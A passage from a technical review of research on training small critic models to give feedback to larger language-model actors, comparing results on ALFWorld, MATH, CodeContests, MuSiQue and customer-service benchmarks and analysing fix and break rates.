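The gate's advantage was largest for the smallest models, at 8.5 to 10.4 points. It fell to one point at 32 billion parameters in ALFWorld and was nearly zero at 7 billion in BabyAI. False alarms could explain this pattern, since a weak critic does less damage when it is used less often, while a strong one can be trusted with more steps. WebShop fits the pattern less well, because the gate was still ahead by 4.6 points at the largest size. The test increases the size of the actor and critic together, so it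 can't show which one's size matters.

Constant criticism wins only on BabyAI at 32 billion parameters, and that result may be a clerical error. Its success rate of 86.2% and its 308,000 tokens per run are identical to the ALFWorld figures at the same size. The drop to 308,000 also looks out of place because token use with constant criticism rises from 356,000 to 382,000 over the three smaller BabyAI models. Until someone confirms the result, it is poor evidence that large critics should comment at every step.

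The main ALFWorld result is also inconsistent with a separate test of the gate. With the same 7-billion-parameter pair, success with constant criticism is 74.8% in the table above but 62.0% in that test. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 62.0% may come from an actor that didn't learn, because LAC, an earlier method that also consults a critic at every step, scored 61.2% with a fixed actor and 74.2% with one that learned. If so, it should be compared with the 72.3% that the gated critic scored with a fixed actor. The gate's advantage would then be 10.3 points without learning and 3.5 with it, rather than the 16.3 points that the separate test suggests.

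### A warning without advice

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) also tested critics in ALFWorld, with a much less encouraging result. The critic was a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The critic did not explain what was wrong or propose anything better.

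The critic was very good at predicting failure. On question-answering and general-assistant tasks it had not seen, it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet it didn't improve any of the three actors on these tasks. On HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from several documents, GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% in the best version, and Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to below 39% in every version. In ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B won 5.8% of games by itself, the best version added 2.8 points.

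A 14-billion-parameter critic predicted failure slightly less well than the 0.6-billion-parameter one trained with the same settings. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of varied training data. They also estimate that perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agent still has to recover after the interruption.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld games, the fix rate was about 12% and the break rate about 56%. At these rates, the break-even condition implies that the critic helps only an agent that fails more than about 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic helped. But the rates come from matching separate runs of the same game. An agent that wins about one game in ten will often lose on a second try even without a critic, so the 56% probably overstates the harm the critic did.

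The two ALFWorld results differ by more than 40 points, and a likely reason is that the critics give different kinds of feedback. Park and colleagues' critic names a specific action, while Vasudev and colleagues' critic only signals that something is going wrong. The limit on actions may also contribute. Vasudev and colleagues allowed 15 actions per game, while the plain 7-billion-parameter agent in Park and colleagues' experiment took an average of 15.8 steps in the games it won. Some of the failures may have been games that the agent had too few actions left to win, even with good advice.

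## Training small critics for mathematics, code and text

A prompted critic gets no signal about whether its comments help. Training supplies one, and the designer can score a comment by how closely it resembles a good one, whether its verdict on the attempt is correct, or how well the actor does after reading it. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried all three on tasks that end in a single written answer, usually with a frozen actor. The choice of score made a large difference, although part of the improvement credited to critics came from giving the actor a second attempt.

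### Imitation and word overlap

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times the critic's size. They first trained the critic to imitate existing critiques, such as one saying that a plan for loading a dishwasher left out opening the soap dispenser. They then used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led GPT-3 to a better revision. For plans and summaries, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words, pairs of words and longer sequences a text shares with a reference answer.

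The critic beat other ways of generating critiques by up to a relative 10% on measures of text similarity. It had to judge whether anything needed fixing without help from an oracle. However, word overlap is a poor measure of correctness. In one example, a summary wrongly calls a man named Bill the hero's father, and correcting that error would barely change the score.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, trained critics by imitation alone. They collected flawed solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step critique of each solution, given a correct solution and sometimes the location of the error. The actor then revised each solution ten times using the critique, and they kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions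 were correct. They fine-tuned critics on the resulting 76,321 examples.

The table shows the percentage of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 actor solved with each critic. The researchers had also trained this actor to revise.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Trained Llama 3, 8B | 63.3 | 24.3 |
| Trained Llama 3, 70B | 76.9 | 33.9 |
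| Prompted GPT-4o | 79.5 | 40.0 |

With the same training data, the 70B critic helped much more than the 8B critic, possibly because revision with it spoiled fewer right answers. If the paper's "helpfulness" score is the fix rate, the published accuracies imply that revision with the 8B critic turned about 37% of the right answers on MATH into wrong ones, compared with 18% for the 70B critic.

Xi and colleagues then paired a trained 3-billion-parameter critic with Qwen2.5 actors of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The critic helped actors of every size. As the actor grew, the gain became marginal on GSM8K but remained substantial on MATH, even for the largest actor. Gains were greater when an oracle passed only wrong answers to the critic, which fits the break-even formula.

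### Scoring the critique by the revised program

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning (CTRL), which rewards a critic based on what happens to the actor's program. The actor is Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, and the critic is trained from the same model.

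1. The actor writes a program, and the researchers run it on the problem's tests.
2. The model writes a critique with a hint based on the results. The hint may say that the program is right, suggest starting afresh, or give the details of a failed test.
3. The researchers remove the hint and train the critic to produce the same critique without it.
4. The critic then writes eight critiques of each program, and the actor revises once from each. A revision earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes the more successful critiques more likely.

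After training, the critic works without test results. It writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and revision stops when the verdict is "correct".

The published percentages for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, correspond to five attempts at each of 165 problems. Converting them to counts shows what each stage of training changed. The actor is always Qwen2.5-Coder.

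| Critic | Wrong attempts fixed (of 760) | Right attempts broken (of 65) | Right after revision (of 825) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 19 | 15 | 69 |
| After imitation (step 3) | 29 | 25 | 69 |
| After reinforcement learning (step 4) | 39 | 7 | 97 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 40 | 17 | 88 |

Training the critic to imitate example critiques increased fixes and breaks equally, so there was no net gain. A likely reason is that the example critiques drew on test results, and the critic learned to write just as confidently without seeing any. Reinforcement learning then cut the breaks from 25 to 7. The trained critic fixed almost the same number of programs as GPT-4o, so its lead over GPT-4o also came from causing fewer breaks.

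The trained critic and the untrained model with access to the test results both reached 97. Five rounds of revision with the trained critic raised the success rate from 7.9% to 16.2%. But these problems are difficult for this actor. At the rates in the table, one round of revision would lower the success rate of an actor that already solved more than about 32% of the problems.

Xie and colleagues also tested the trained critic with GPT-4o as the actor, without retraining the critic. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. The untrained critic lowered it to 20.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, the untrained critic helped more, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 32.3% to 35.4%, compared with 33.4% for the trained critic. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the trained critic made almost no difference.

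The paper presents this as a weak critic helping a strong actor, but judging by how each model scored alone, that description fits only CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 30.5% by itself, close to GPT-4o's 32.3%, and on MBPP+ the two were practically tied. The evidence for a trained critic helping a clearly stronger actor therefore comes from one benchmark, where one revision raised the score by the equivalent of about four problems.

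Xie and colleagues first compared untrained critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that could see test results. They concluded that critics less capable than their actors usually make results worse, and chose to train only the 32B model. The evidence is thin, because the reported changes are relative percentages consistent with starting counts of only 9 to 11 solved problems. If those counts are right, the three pairings with a smaller critic than actor changed the number solved by −1, 0 and +3.

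### Counting the revisions a judge prefers

Tests can't score a dialogue or a summary, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critique according to how often a judge prefers the revision to the original. In this method, called refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), a critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the actor revises the draft five times from each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the draft twice, with the order switched the second time. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average is the critique's utility, *U*.

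Using several revisions makes the score less dependent on a lucky rewrite. Training then aims to change the critic's probability of writing each critique *c* so that

log [ *p*new(*c*) / *p*old(*c*) ] = *U*(*c*) / *β* − log *Z*,

where *Z* is an average over the four critiques that keeps the probabilities in proportion. With their setting of *β* = 0.1, a critique with a utility of 0.8 should become about 7.4 times as likely relative to one with 0.6, because *e*² ≈ 7.4.

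The tests covered dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code, with five Llama models as actors. The critics commented on every draft, and GPT-4, which was not the judge used in training, compared the revisions with the drafts. Utility, on a scale where 100 means that the judge always prefers the revision, was 81.1 with a trained LLaMA-2-7B critic, 70.8 with the same critic before training and 72.4 with an untrained LLaMA-2-70B critic. The trained 7B critic also led to more correct answers than the 70B critic on all ten benchmarks that had answer keys or tests.

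Compared with a newer large model, a small critic trained on a judge's preferences could make up for its size in overall quality, but not fully in mathematics. A trained LLaMA-3-8B critic reached a utility of 84.3, against 82.2 for an untrained LLaMA-3-70B critic, but its feedback led to fewer correct answers after revision on MATH (32.3% against 36.9%) and GSM8K (71.0% against 76.1%).

Yu and colleagues also trained critics to write critiques that the judge rated higher. This raised utility only from 70.8 to 72.3 for the LLaMA-2-7B critic, and lowered it for LLaMA-3-8B. In their examples, these critics wrote thorough analyses, but their suggestions were vague or the actor couldn't carry them out. Kim and colleagues, who worked on the same problem with TAIScore, saw a smaller advantage for rewards based on the revision.

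Revision without a critique is the baseline for measuring how much the critics contributed. The table gives GPT-4's average rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the weakest and strongest actors. The strongest actor did not appear in training.

| Version of the answer | LLaMA-2-7B actor | LLaMA-3-70B actor |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4.84 | 5.82 |
| Revised without a critique | 5.34 | 6.78 |
| With untrained LLaMA-2-7B critic | 5.63 | 6.54 |
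| With untrained LLaMA-2-70B critic | 5.91 | 6.58 |
| With untrained LLaMA-3-70B critic | 6.23 | 6.70 |
| With trained LLaMA-2-7B critic | 5.82 | 7.21 |
| With trained LLaMA-3-8B critic | 6.37 | 6.95 |

Every untrained critic helped the weak actor, but the strong actor did better with no critique than with a critique from any of them, including its own. It did better still with either trained critic, but a second attempt without a critique accounts for about 70% of its improvement with the best critic shown here.

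Three doctoral students also preferred the trained 8B critic's comments to LLaMA-3-70B's in 66% of cases, and preferred LLaMA-3-70B's in 15.5%. They preferred the revisions based on the 8B critic's comments in 43% of cases and those based on LLaMA-3-70B's in 23.5%, so a better critique often made no noticeable difference to the final text.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues asked why critics rewarded only for the actor's revision remain poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They compared three rewards on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic.

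| Reward | Wrong → right | Right → right | Right → wrong | Wrong → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the revision right? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bonus for corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rewards produced the cautious critics described earlier. These two rewards differ only by a constant for any given first attempt, so they rank the possible critiques of it identically. The correction bonus produced aggressive critics instead. Each critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

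A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is right, and suppose, as in the earlier example, that an objection repairs a wrong attempt 40% of the time and ruins a right one 30% of the time. If the reward is for a right final answer, objecting raises the expected reward only when 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.3*q*, or *q* < 57%. With the correction bonus, ruining a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward whenever *q* < 87%.

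The 3B actor got 66% of GSM8K problems right. A critic that couldn't tell good answers from bad would therefore score highest by approving everything under the first reward and objecting to everything under the correction bonus. The first reward measures the right thing, but a critic that starts with poor judgment can improve its score by becoming more cautious about objecting, without learning to recognise errors.

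*Critique-RL* adds a direct reward for the verdict, in two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the attempt matches the truth and 0 otherwise, and the actor's revision plays no part. In the second, the reward is

*R* = (1 if the revision is right) + *β*₁ × (1 if the verdict is right),

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. The answer key supplies these rewards during training, but the critic doesn't have it at test time.

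With a 7B critic and a 7B actor, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% to 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for a critic trained with CTRL's method in the same set-up. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the CTRL version. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 87.7%, but on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, it rose by only 2.4 points. All of these figures may be somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best results from training.

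Skipping the first stage hurt performance slightly less than removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second. With the 3B model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 47.3% without the reward and penalty. Training also improved the critics' advice when an oracle selected the wrong answers for them, so the gains did not come only from better verdicts.

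Xi and colleagues also adapted the method to news summaries, using a reward model's score in place of an answer key. The trained 7B critic raised the score by 1.12 points, compared with 0.25 for the untrained one. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final score, so this is weaker evidence than the results in mathematics.

### When the actor is stronger than the critic

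The table collects the main results with trained critics. In none of these rows did an oracle decide which attempts to revise.

| Study | Critic | Actor | Benchmark | Right before → after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues (2024) | 8B | 8B | MATH | 17.2% → 24.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 32B | 32B | CodeContests | 7.9% → 11.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 32B | GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6% → 23.0% |
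| Yu and colleagues | 7B | Average of five, 7B to 70B | MATH | 17.1% → 24.2% |
| Xi and colleagues, *Critique-RL* | 7B | 7B | MATH | 45.7% → 58.4% |
| Xi and colleagues, *Critique-RL* | 7B | 72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% → 80.3% |

The largest gap between critic and actor gave the smallest gain, and much of that gain may come from revision without a critique. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, revising without a critique raised the actors' score on MATH to 22.9%, which was most of the gain they made with the trained 7B critic (24.2%).

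*Critique-RL* shows this effect unusually clearly. Xi and colleagues paired 7B critics with two stronger actors, Qwen2.5-72B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, and tested the pairs on MATH-500 and on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems outside the training data. "Verdicts right" is the percentage of first attempts that the critic judged correctly. The "approve everything" rows give the score of a critic that calls every answer right.

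| Actor and critic | MATH-500 gain | MATH-500 verdicts right | TheoremQA gain | TheoremQA verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **72B actor:** approve everything | – | 79.1 | – | 21.4 |
| Critic trained by imitation | +0.1 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 23.0 |
| Critic trained with CTRL's method | +0.3 | 79.4 | +0.1 | 21.1 |
| *Critique-RL* critic | +1.2 | 89.2 | +2.1 | 46.6 |
| **R1 actor:** approve everything | – | 84.6 | – | 21.6 |
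| Critic trained by imitation | +1.0 | 83.4 | +8.1 | 24.4 |
| Critic trained with CTRL's method | +1.2 | 84.8 | +7.4 | 21.3 |
| *Critique-RL* critic | +2.0 | 93.0 | +8.8 | 51.1 |

The critics trained by imitation or with CTRL's method did little better than approving everything, and on TheoremQA they probably approved nearly every answer. The R1 actor still gained 7 to 8 points there. A critic that approves an answer is unlikely to explain how to fix it, so most of that gain must come from giving the actor another turn. The *Critique-RL* critic improved on the imitation-trained critic's result by less than one point.

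With the 72B actor, the other critics added almost nothing, so the gains of 1.2 and 2.1 points are more likely to come from the critique. These gains are still small, about 6 problems in 500 and 17 in 800. The critic's judgment was also worse outside its training data: on TheoremQA, it would have scored 79% by rejecting every answer.

### Advice or answers

Polezhaev and colleagues warn about critics that learn to dictate the answer. The warning applies most obviously to mathematics problems. Such a critic would be of little use on problems it can't solve.

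In an example from Xi and colleagues (2024), the critic gives away the answer. The problem is to count the positive whole numbers *x* for which *x*² + 4*x* + 4 is less than 20, and the actor answers 5. The critic points out a mistake in the second step and adds that the correct count is 2, and the revised answer is 2. The critic's training data would encourage this, because GPT-4o often had access to a correct solution when it wrote the critiques, and the filter kept those that led to right answers. A critique that contains the answer is very likely to pass that filter.

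Xie and colleagues tell their critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward doesn't penalize it for doing so. One of its critiques recommends a specific data structure and lists the steps for using it. The actor still has to write the code, but the critique gives away much of the method. The trained critic's comments also led to larger rewrites than the model's self-critiques did. The average similarity between old and new programs was 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 with self-critique. The larger rewrites could result from better advice about a flawed approach or from critiques that outline the solution.

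None of these studies reports how often critiques contain the answer, or masks the answer as *Feedback Friction* did. They also don't report how well the critics solve the problems after training. This matters because Zhou and colleagues found that models often check an answer by solving the problem, so rewarding correct verdicts can also train critics to solve the problems.

The indirect evidence on whether critics help mainly by supplying solutions is mixed. On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved many more problems than Qwen2.5-Coder, yet the trained Qwen critic helped the Qwen actor slightly more than GPT-4o did. If supplying solutions were the main benefit, GPT-4o should have helped more. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, however, the untrained LLaMA-3-70B critic raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 42% to 76%, but on the harder GPQA only from 28% to 30%. We'd expect this pattern if a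 capable critic passes on answers to problems it can solve, though easy mistakes are also easier to explain.

### More attempts, or a better actor

A revised answer requires two answers from the actor and a critique, so it takes about as much compute as three fresh answers if the models are the same size, or slightly more than two if the critic is much smaller. A fair test should therefore compare revision with a majority vote over several of the actor's own answers.

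In the 2024 experiments by Xi and colleagues, the accuracy of voting without a critic soon levelled off, even with two or three times as many answers. With the same amount of computation, adding the critic raised accuracy by 12.4% on GSM8K and 14.8% on MATH. A critic can help by reducing the votes for a common wrong answer that would otherwise outnumber the right one.

Xi and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Critique-RL* by also training the actor. Training the 7B actor directly with reinforcement learning raised its MATH score from 45.7% to 49.8%. The table compares the original actor and its trained critic with this trained actor, which has three times as many answers to vote on.

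| Revised answers in the vote | Original actor with critic | Trained actor, three times as many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 65.9% | 56.8% |

One revised answer beat a vote over twelve answers from the trained actor. But SCoRe, which trains the actor to correct itself without a separate critic, reached 56.5%. Training a single model to revise its own answers therefore gives most of the advantage over direct training.

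The choice of actor can also matter far more than the choice of critic. The 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.6% on MATH-500 without a critic. The comparison is imperfect because the test sets differ slightly and this actor was distilled from a much stronger model, but it shows that the 58.4% is well below what an actor of this size can reach with other training.

Xie and colleagues compare their critic with repeated sampling only in a simulation. The simulated "strong" critic fixes 30% of wrong programs per round and breaks 10% of correct ones. In its first round on CodeContests, their trained critic broke a similar share of correct programs (11%) but fixed only 5% of wrong ones. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether the trained critic is worth the compute it uses.

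A critic can also improve the actor's training, even if the actor is later used without it. Xi and colleagues (2024) had the actor answer training problems, used the answer key to find its mistakes, and had the critic comment on those. They then trained the actor on its correct answers, including the successful revisions. The table shows accuracy with one answer per problem, without and with the critic at test time.

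| How the actor was trained | GSM8K, alone / with critic | MATH, alone / with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions and example revisions | 54.8 / 63.3 | 17.2 / 24.3 |
| Its own correct answers | 64.6 / 70.2 | 20.2 / 27.0 |
| Its own correct answers and critic-guided revisions | 75.5 / 75.8 | 31.3 / 31.4 |

Training the actor with the critic helped more than consulting the critic at test time, and after that training, consulting the critic brought almost no further improvement. The method requires an answer key for the training problems, but the trained actor can work without the key or the critic. For tasks like these, a small critic may be most useful for producing training data, unless the actor is a commercial model that its users can't retrain.

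## Training small critics for agents

On a mathematics problem, the actor's next answer shows whether a critique helped. But in an agent task, the critic may comment at step three of a thirty-step run, and much of what happens in between has little to do with the comment. Polezhaev and colleagues' method, Caddie, still trains a critic on only the final outcome.

### Rewarding advice by how the run ends

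On MuSiQue, the set of multi-step questions, one round of training works as follows.

1. The actor, a frozen Qwen3-4B, starts searching for evidence, and the software stops it at a random step between the first and the tenth.
2. The critic, which begins as a copy of the same model, reads the run so far and writes 16 critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The actor finishes the run 16 times from the same point, once with each critique in its context.
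4. A critique earns 1 if its run ends with the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.
5. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes the more successful critiques more likely.

All 16 runs share the same beginning, so only the critique and chance can change how they end. Chance has a large effect, since a critique that gives the actor a 60% probability of success still gets no reward 40% of the time. Running each critique five times gave smoother learning curves but similar final results, so Polezhaev and colleagues ran each one only once.

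The method needs no example critiques or labels for individual steps. (*Steer, Don't Solve*, a 2026 paper by Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, instead trains critics for coding agents on a stronger model's critiques and a judge's preferences.) But the software must be able to restore the same intermediate state 16 times, which is easy when the actor searches a fixed set of documents and harder when it has changed files and started programs.

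Even if all 16 critiques tend to hurt the actor, training still favours the least harmful ones. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing each critique with the actor's success rate from the same point without a critique. On a check of 20 questions, this version improved faster at first but later fell behind. They suggest it fell behind because, once most critiques are better than none, even the weaker ones in a group get a positive signal. With so few questions, it is uncertain which of the two rewards is better.

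At test time, the actor decides when to call the critic, up to three times per run, and its instructions encourage at least one call. Each call requests general feedback and can't include a specific question. The feedback then stays in the actor's context.

### One small critic, four actors

The table shows the percentage of MuSiQue questions answered correctly when the actor searches twenty supplied passages. It covers 200 questions with eight runs each, and lists the actors in order of solo score. The trained critic was trained with only one actor, Qwen3-4B.

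| Actor | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B critic | Prompted Kimi K3 critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.56 | 23.25 | 29.13 | 46.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44 | 34.75 | 36.00 | 41.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56 | 34.44 | 30.19 | 51.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63 | 45.31 | 41.13 | 55.94 |

Both prompted critics helped the two weaker actors and hurt the two stronger ones, as the break-even formula would predict for critics that raise many false alarms. Kimi K3 lowered both stronger actors' scores more than the small critic did. Its worst result came when it reviewed its own work, and the score fell by 8.4 points. That drop is a little over two standard errors if the two sets of runs are independent. The other three losses are small enough to be due to chance, though the comparisons are somewhat more precise than this suggests because all the runs used the same questions.

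The trained critic helped all four actors, by 9 to 25 points. Compared with the prompted 4B critic, which is the same model before training, it added 23.6 points for the 4B actor, 6.9 for the 30B, 16.6 for Kimi K3 and 10.6 for the 27B. (The runs without a critic are a less exact baseline, because they lack the instructions about when to ask for help, which also tell the actor to check its evidence.)

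With the trained critic, the 4B actor overtook the 30B actor despite starting seven points behind. The critic had probably adapted to the weaknesses of the actor it was trained with, as the critics did in Kim and colleagues' writing experiment.

Kimi K3 is the largest of these models, but in this test it scores eight points below a 27-billion-parameter one. This is probably because the actors had only 8,192 tokens of context, which an actor that retrieves a lot of text can fill before it answers. The table therefore can't show how much a small critic would help Kimi K3 under normal conditions.

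The context limit may also favour the trained critic. A critique of up to 512 tokens leaves less room for evidence, so useless advice does more harm than it would in a longer context. Training under the same limit could also teach a critic to prompt the actor to answer while it still has room. Repeating the test with a longer context would measure the limit's effect, and a fixed reminder to answer soon would be a useful control.

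### Wikipedia and household games

The benefit was much smaller when the actors had to search Wikipedia. A critic trained in this setting raised the 4B actor's score from 10.4% to 21.1%, but Kimi K3, prompted as a critic without any training, raised it to 19.2%. Among the actors the critic had not trained with, the 30B and 27B models gained 0.81 points each and Kimi K3 gained 6.19. The benefit may have been smaller because the supplied passages always contain the evidence, while a Wikipedia search can miss it even when the critic gives good advice about what to look for.

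In ALFWorld, a household game, a separate critic trained on three of the six task types raised the 4B actor's success rate across all six from 23.8% to 49.7%. A prompted Kimi K3 critic raised it to 30.2%, while the untrained 4B critic lowered it to 20.2%. By contrast, a prompted 3B critic added about 50 points for a 7B actor in the experiment by Park and colleagues, but that critic chose the action itself, and its instructions included a checklist that the actor lacked. Polezhaev and colleagues put similar rules, such as never repeating an action that changed nothing, in the actor's own instructions whenever it has a critic, which leaves an untrained critic with less to add.

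### Small advisors for commercial models

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, had already trained small advisors on the outcomes of a frozen actor. In one test, the actor gets a person's tax profile and the full filing instructions, makes a first calculation of the amount owed or refunded, and revises it after reading the advisor's comments.

GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which it had never been paired with, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set has only 25 tax profiles, so the GPT-5.2 gain amounts to between four and five profiles. Still, the pattern matches the MuSiQue table, where an untrained small critic hurts a capable actor and a trained one helps it.

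How much of an advisor's gain carries over to a stronger actor depends on how much that actor can still improve. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to the reference translation from 33.1 to 45.8. The same advisor added 1.6 points for GPT-5, which scored 46.2 alone. On the tax returns, by contrast, GPT-5.2 started only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, so it had about as much to gain.

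Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor to make a coding agent solve software issues in fewer steps. Before training, the advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of issues solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. After training, the agent needed 14.4 steps and solved 61.2% again. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3 with the same advisor, without solving fewer issues. (That is a reduction of 17%. The abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which matches the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

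### From trivia to customer service

In a harder test of their critics, Polezhaev and colleagues changed the task as well as the actor. DeepDive has questions that require web search, and τ³, an updated version of τ-bench, again has retail and airline customers. The table shows success rates in percent for two actors. "Passages" and "Wikipedia" are the two critics trained on MuSiQue, named after where the actor searched during training. Agent-RRM is an earlier critic trained on a stronger model's critiques and scores.

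| Critic | DeepDive, 4B / 27B actor | Retail, 4B / 27B actor | Airline, 4B / 27B actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.95 / 48.83 | 44.69 / 50.31 | 31.25 / 74.38 |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 28.91 / 46.09 | 42.50 / 53.75 | 31.88 / 74.38 |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 27.34 / 41.80 | 40.31 / 59.69 | 27.50 / 62.50 |
| Agent-RRM | 29.30 / 48.44 | 40.63 / 44.06 | 33.75 / 49.38 |
| Trained, passages | 29.10 / 44.53 | 45.00 / 59.06 | 37.50 / 75.63 |
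| Trained, Wikipedia | 34.38 / 49.80 | 48.75 / 58.12 | 36.88 / 78.12 |

The Wikipedia critic improved every average, adding nearly eight points for the 27B actor on Retail. Its training data included no customer-service conversations, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each domain. The passages critic did well on customer service but lowered the 27B actor's score on DeepDive by 4.3 points.

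Many of these differences are small. Retail has 40 tasks and Airline has 20, each run eight times. On Airline, the Wikipedia critic raises the 27B actor's successful runs from 119 to 125 out of 160. The published standard errors measure only variation between runs of the same tasks, and they would be larger if they also accounted for the choice of tasks.

Prompted Kimi K3 raised the 27B actor's success rate by 9.4 points on Retail and lowered it by 11.9 on Airline. The actor starts at 50% on Retail and 74% on Airline, so the same fix and break rates could explain both results if the break-even point lies between those two figures. But Kimi K3 also lowered the 4B actor's average on both, even though that actor started lower, at 45% on Retail and 31% on Airline. Kimi K3's fix and break rates must therefore vary with the actor or the task, unless those smaller drops are due to chance. Agent-RRM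 lowered the 27B actor's success rate on Airline by 25 points. In some of the published retail examples, it reviewed a plan that the customer had since abandoned and mostly praised the agent's earlier steps.

### When the agent asks, and what the critic advises

When an actor called the Wikipedia critic on these new tasks, it usually did so only once. The actor followed most of the advice completely or in part, and runs with advice succeeded more often than runs of the same tasks without a critic. But the actor chose when to ask, so the runs with advice may differ from the others in ways that also affect success.

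The two actors seemed to need opposite advice on DeepDive. Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and did best when the critic suggested a specific search. The 27B model tended to keep searching after it had found support for the answer and did best when the critic told it to answer. A critic trained with a weak actor can help a stronger one by giving it different advice, provided the critic can recognise from the run which problem the actor has.

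In one run, the actor had found the correct title of a 2019 engineering paper. The prompted 4B critic's feedback was to verify the co-authors' universities, and the actor used its remaining budget doing so without submitting a valid title. In a matching run, the trained critic's feedback was to submit the title as the answer, and the run succeeded.

In some of the other paired examples, the trained critic contributed less than it appears to. In one, an airline customer wanted the cheapest route from Atlanta to Philadelphia. Kimi K3 told the actor to book a $216 connection through Chicago without asking again, while the run with the trained critic ended with a $207 connection through New York. But the actor in that run had found the $207 route before the critic commented. Kimi K3's advice may have prevented a further search in the other run.

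The timing of advice also matters, often for no obvious reason. In a separate test on MuSiQue with supplied passages, the critic gave advice once, at a fixed step. The 4B actor succeeded in 22.1% of runs with advice at step 2, 17.8% at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. The 30B actor did best with advice at step 4. Polezhaev and colleagues can explain some timing effects. On an airline task, for example, advice at step 2 may stop the actor from pursuing the wrong booking, but by step 3 the actor has already committed to it.

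Letting the actor choose when to get a critique avoids tuning a schedule, but it isn't always better. In another test that allowed only one critique, the 27B actor scored 25.9% on Wikipedia questions when the critique came at step 4 and 19.1% when it chose the timing itself. Both are below the 26.7% it scored without a critic. In the main test, which allowed up to three critiques, the same actor scored 27.5%. It isn't clear why a limit of one is so much worse.

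### When the best advice is the answer

The trained critic is instructed to advise without completing the task. But in the search for the engineering paper it quoted the full title, and in customer-service runs it named the function to call and the values to pass to it. Outcome rewards encourage this, because a hint that leads to success 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7, while a correct solution that the actor always copies gets 1.

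When Polezhaev and colleagues applied the method to step-by-step mathematics, within a few hundred training steps the critic began to supply solutions for the actor to follow. In tasks that need a search, the critic can't do this at the start because neither model has found the evidence yet. But once the evidence is in the conversation, the critic can read the answer from it as easily as the actor can.

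The paper doesn't report how well the trained critic answers MuSiQue questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gain comes from better searching and how much from the critic picking out the answer. The gains in customer service make it unlikely that the critic only learned to answer trivia questions, but they could still come from a critic that makes the agent's next decision for it.

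### Training the actor first

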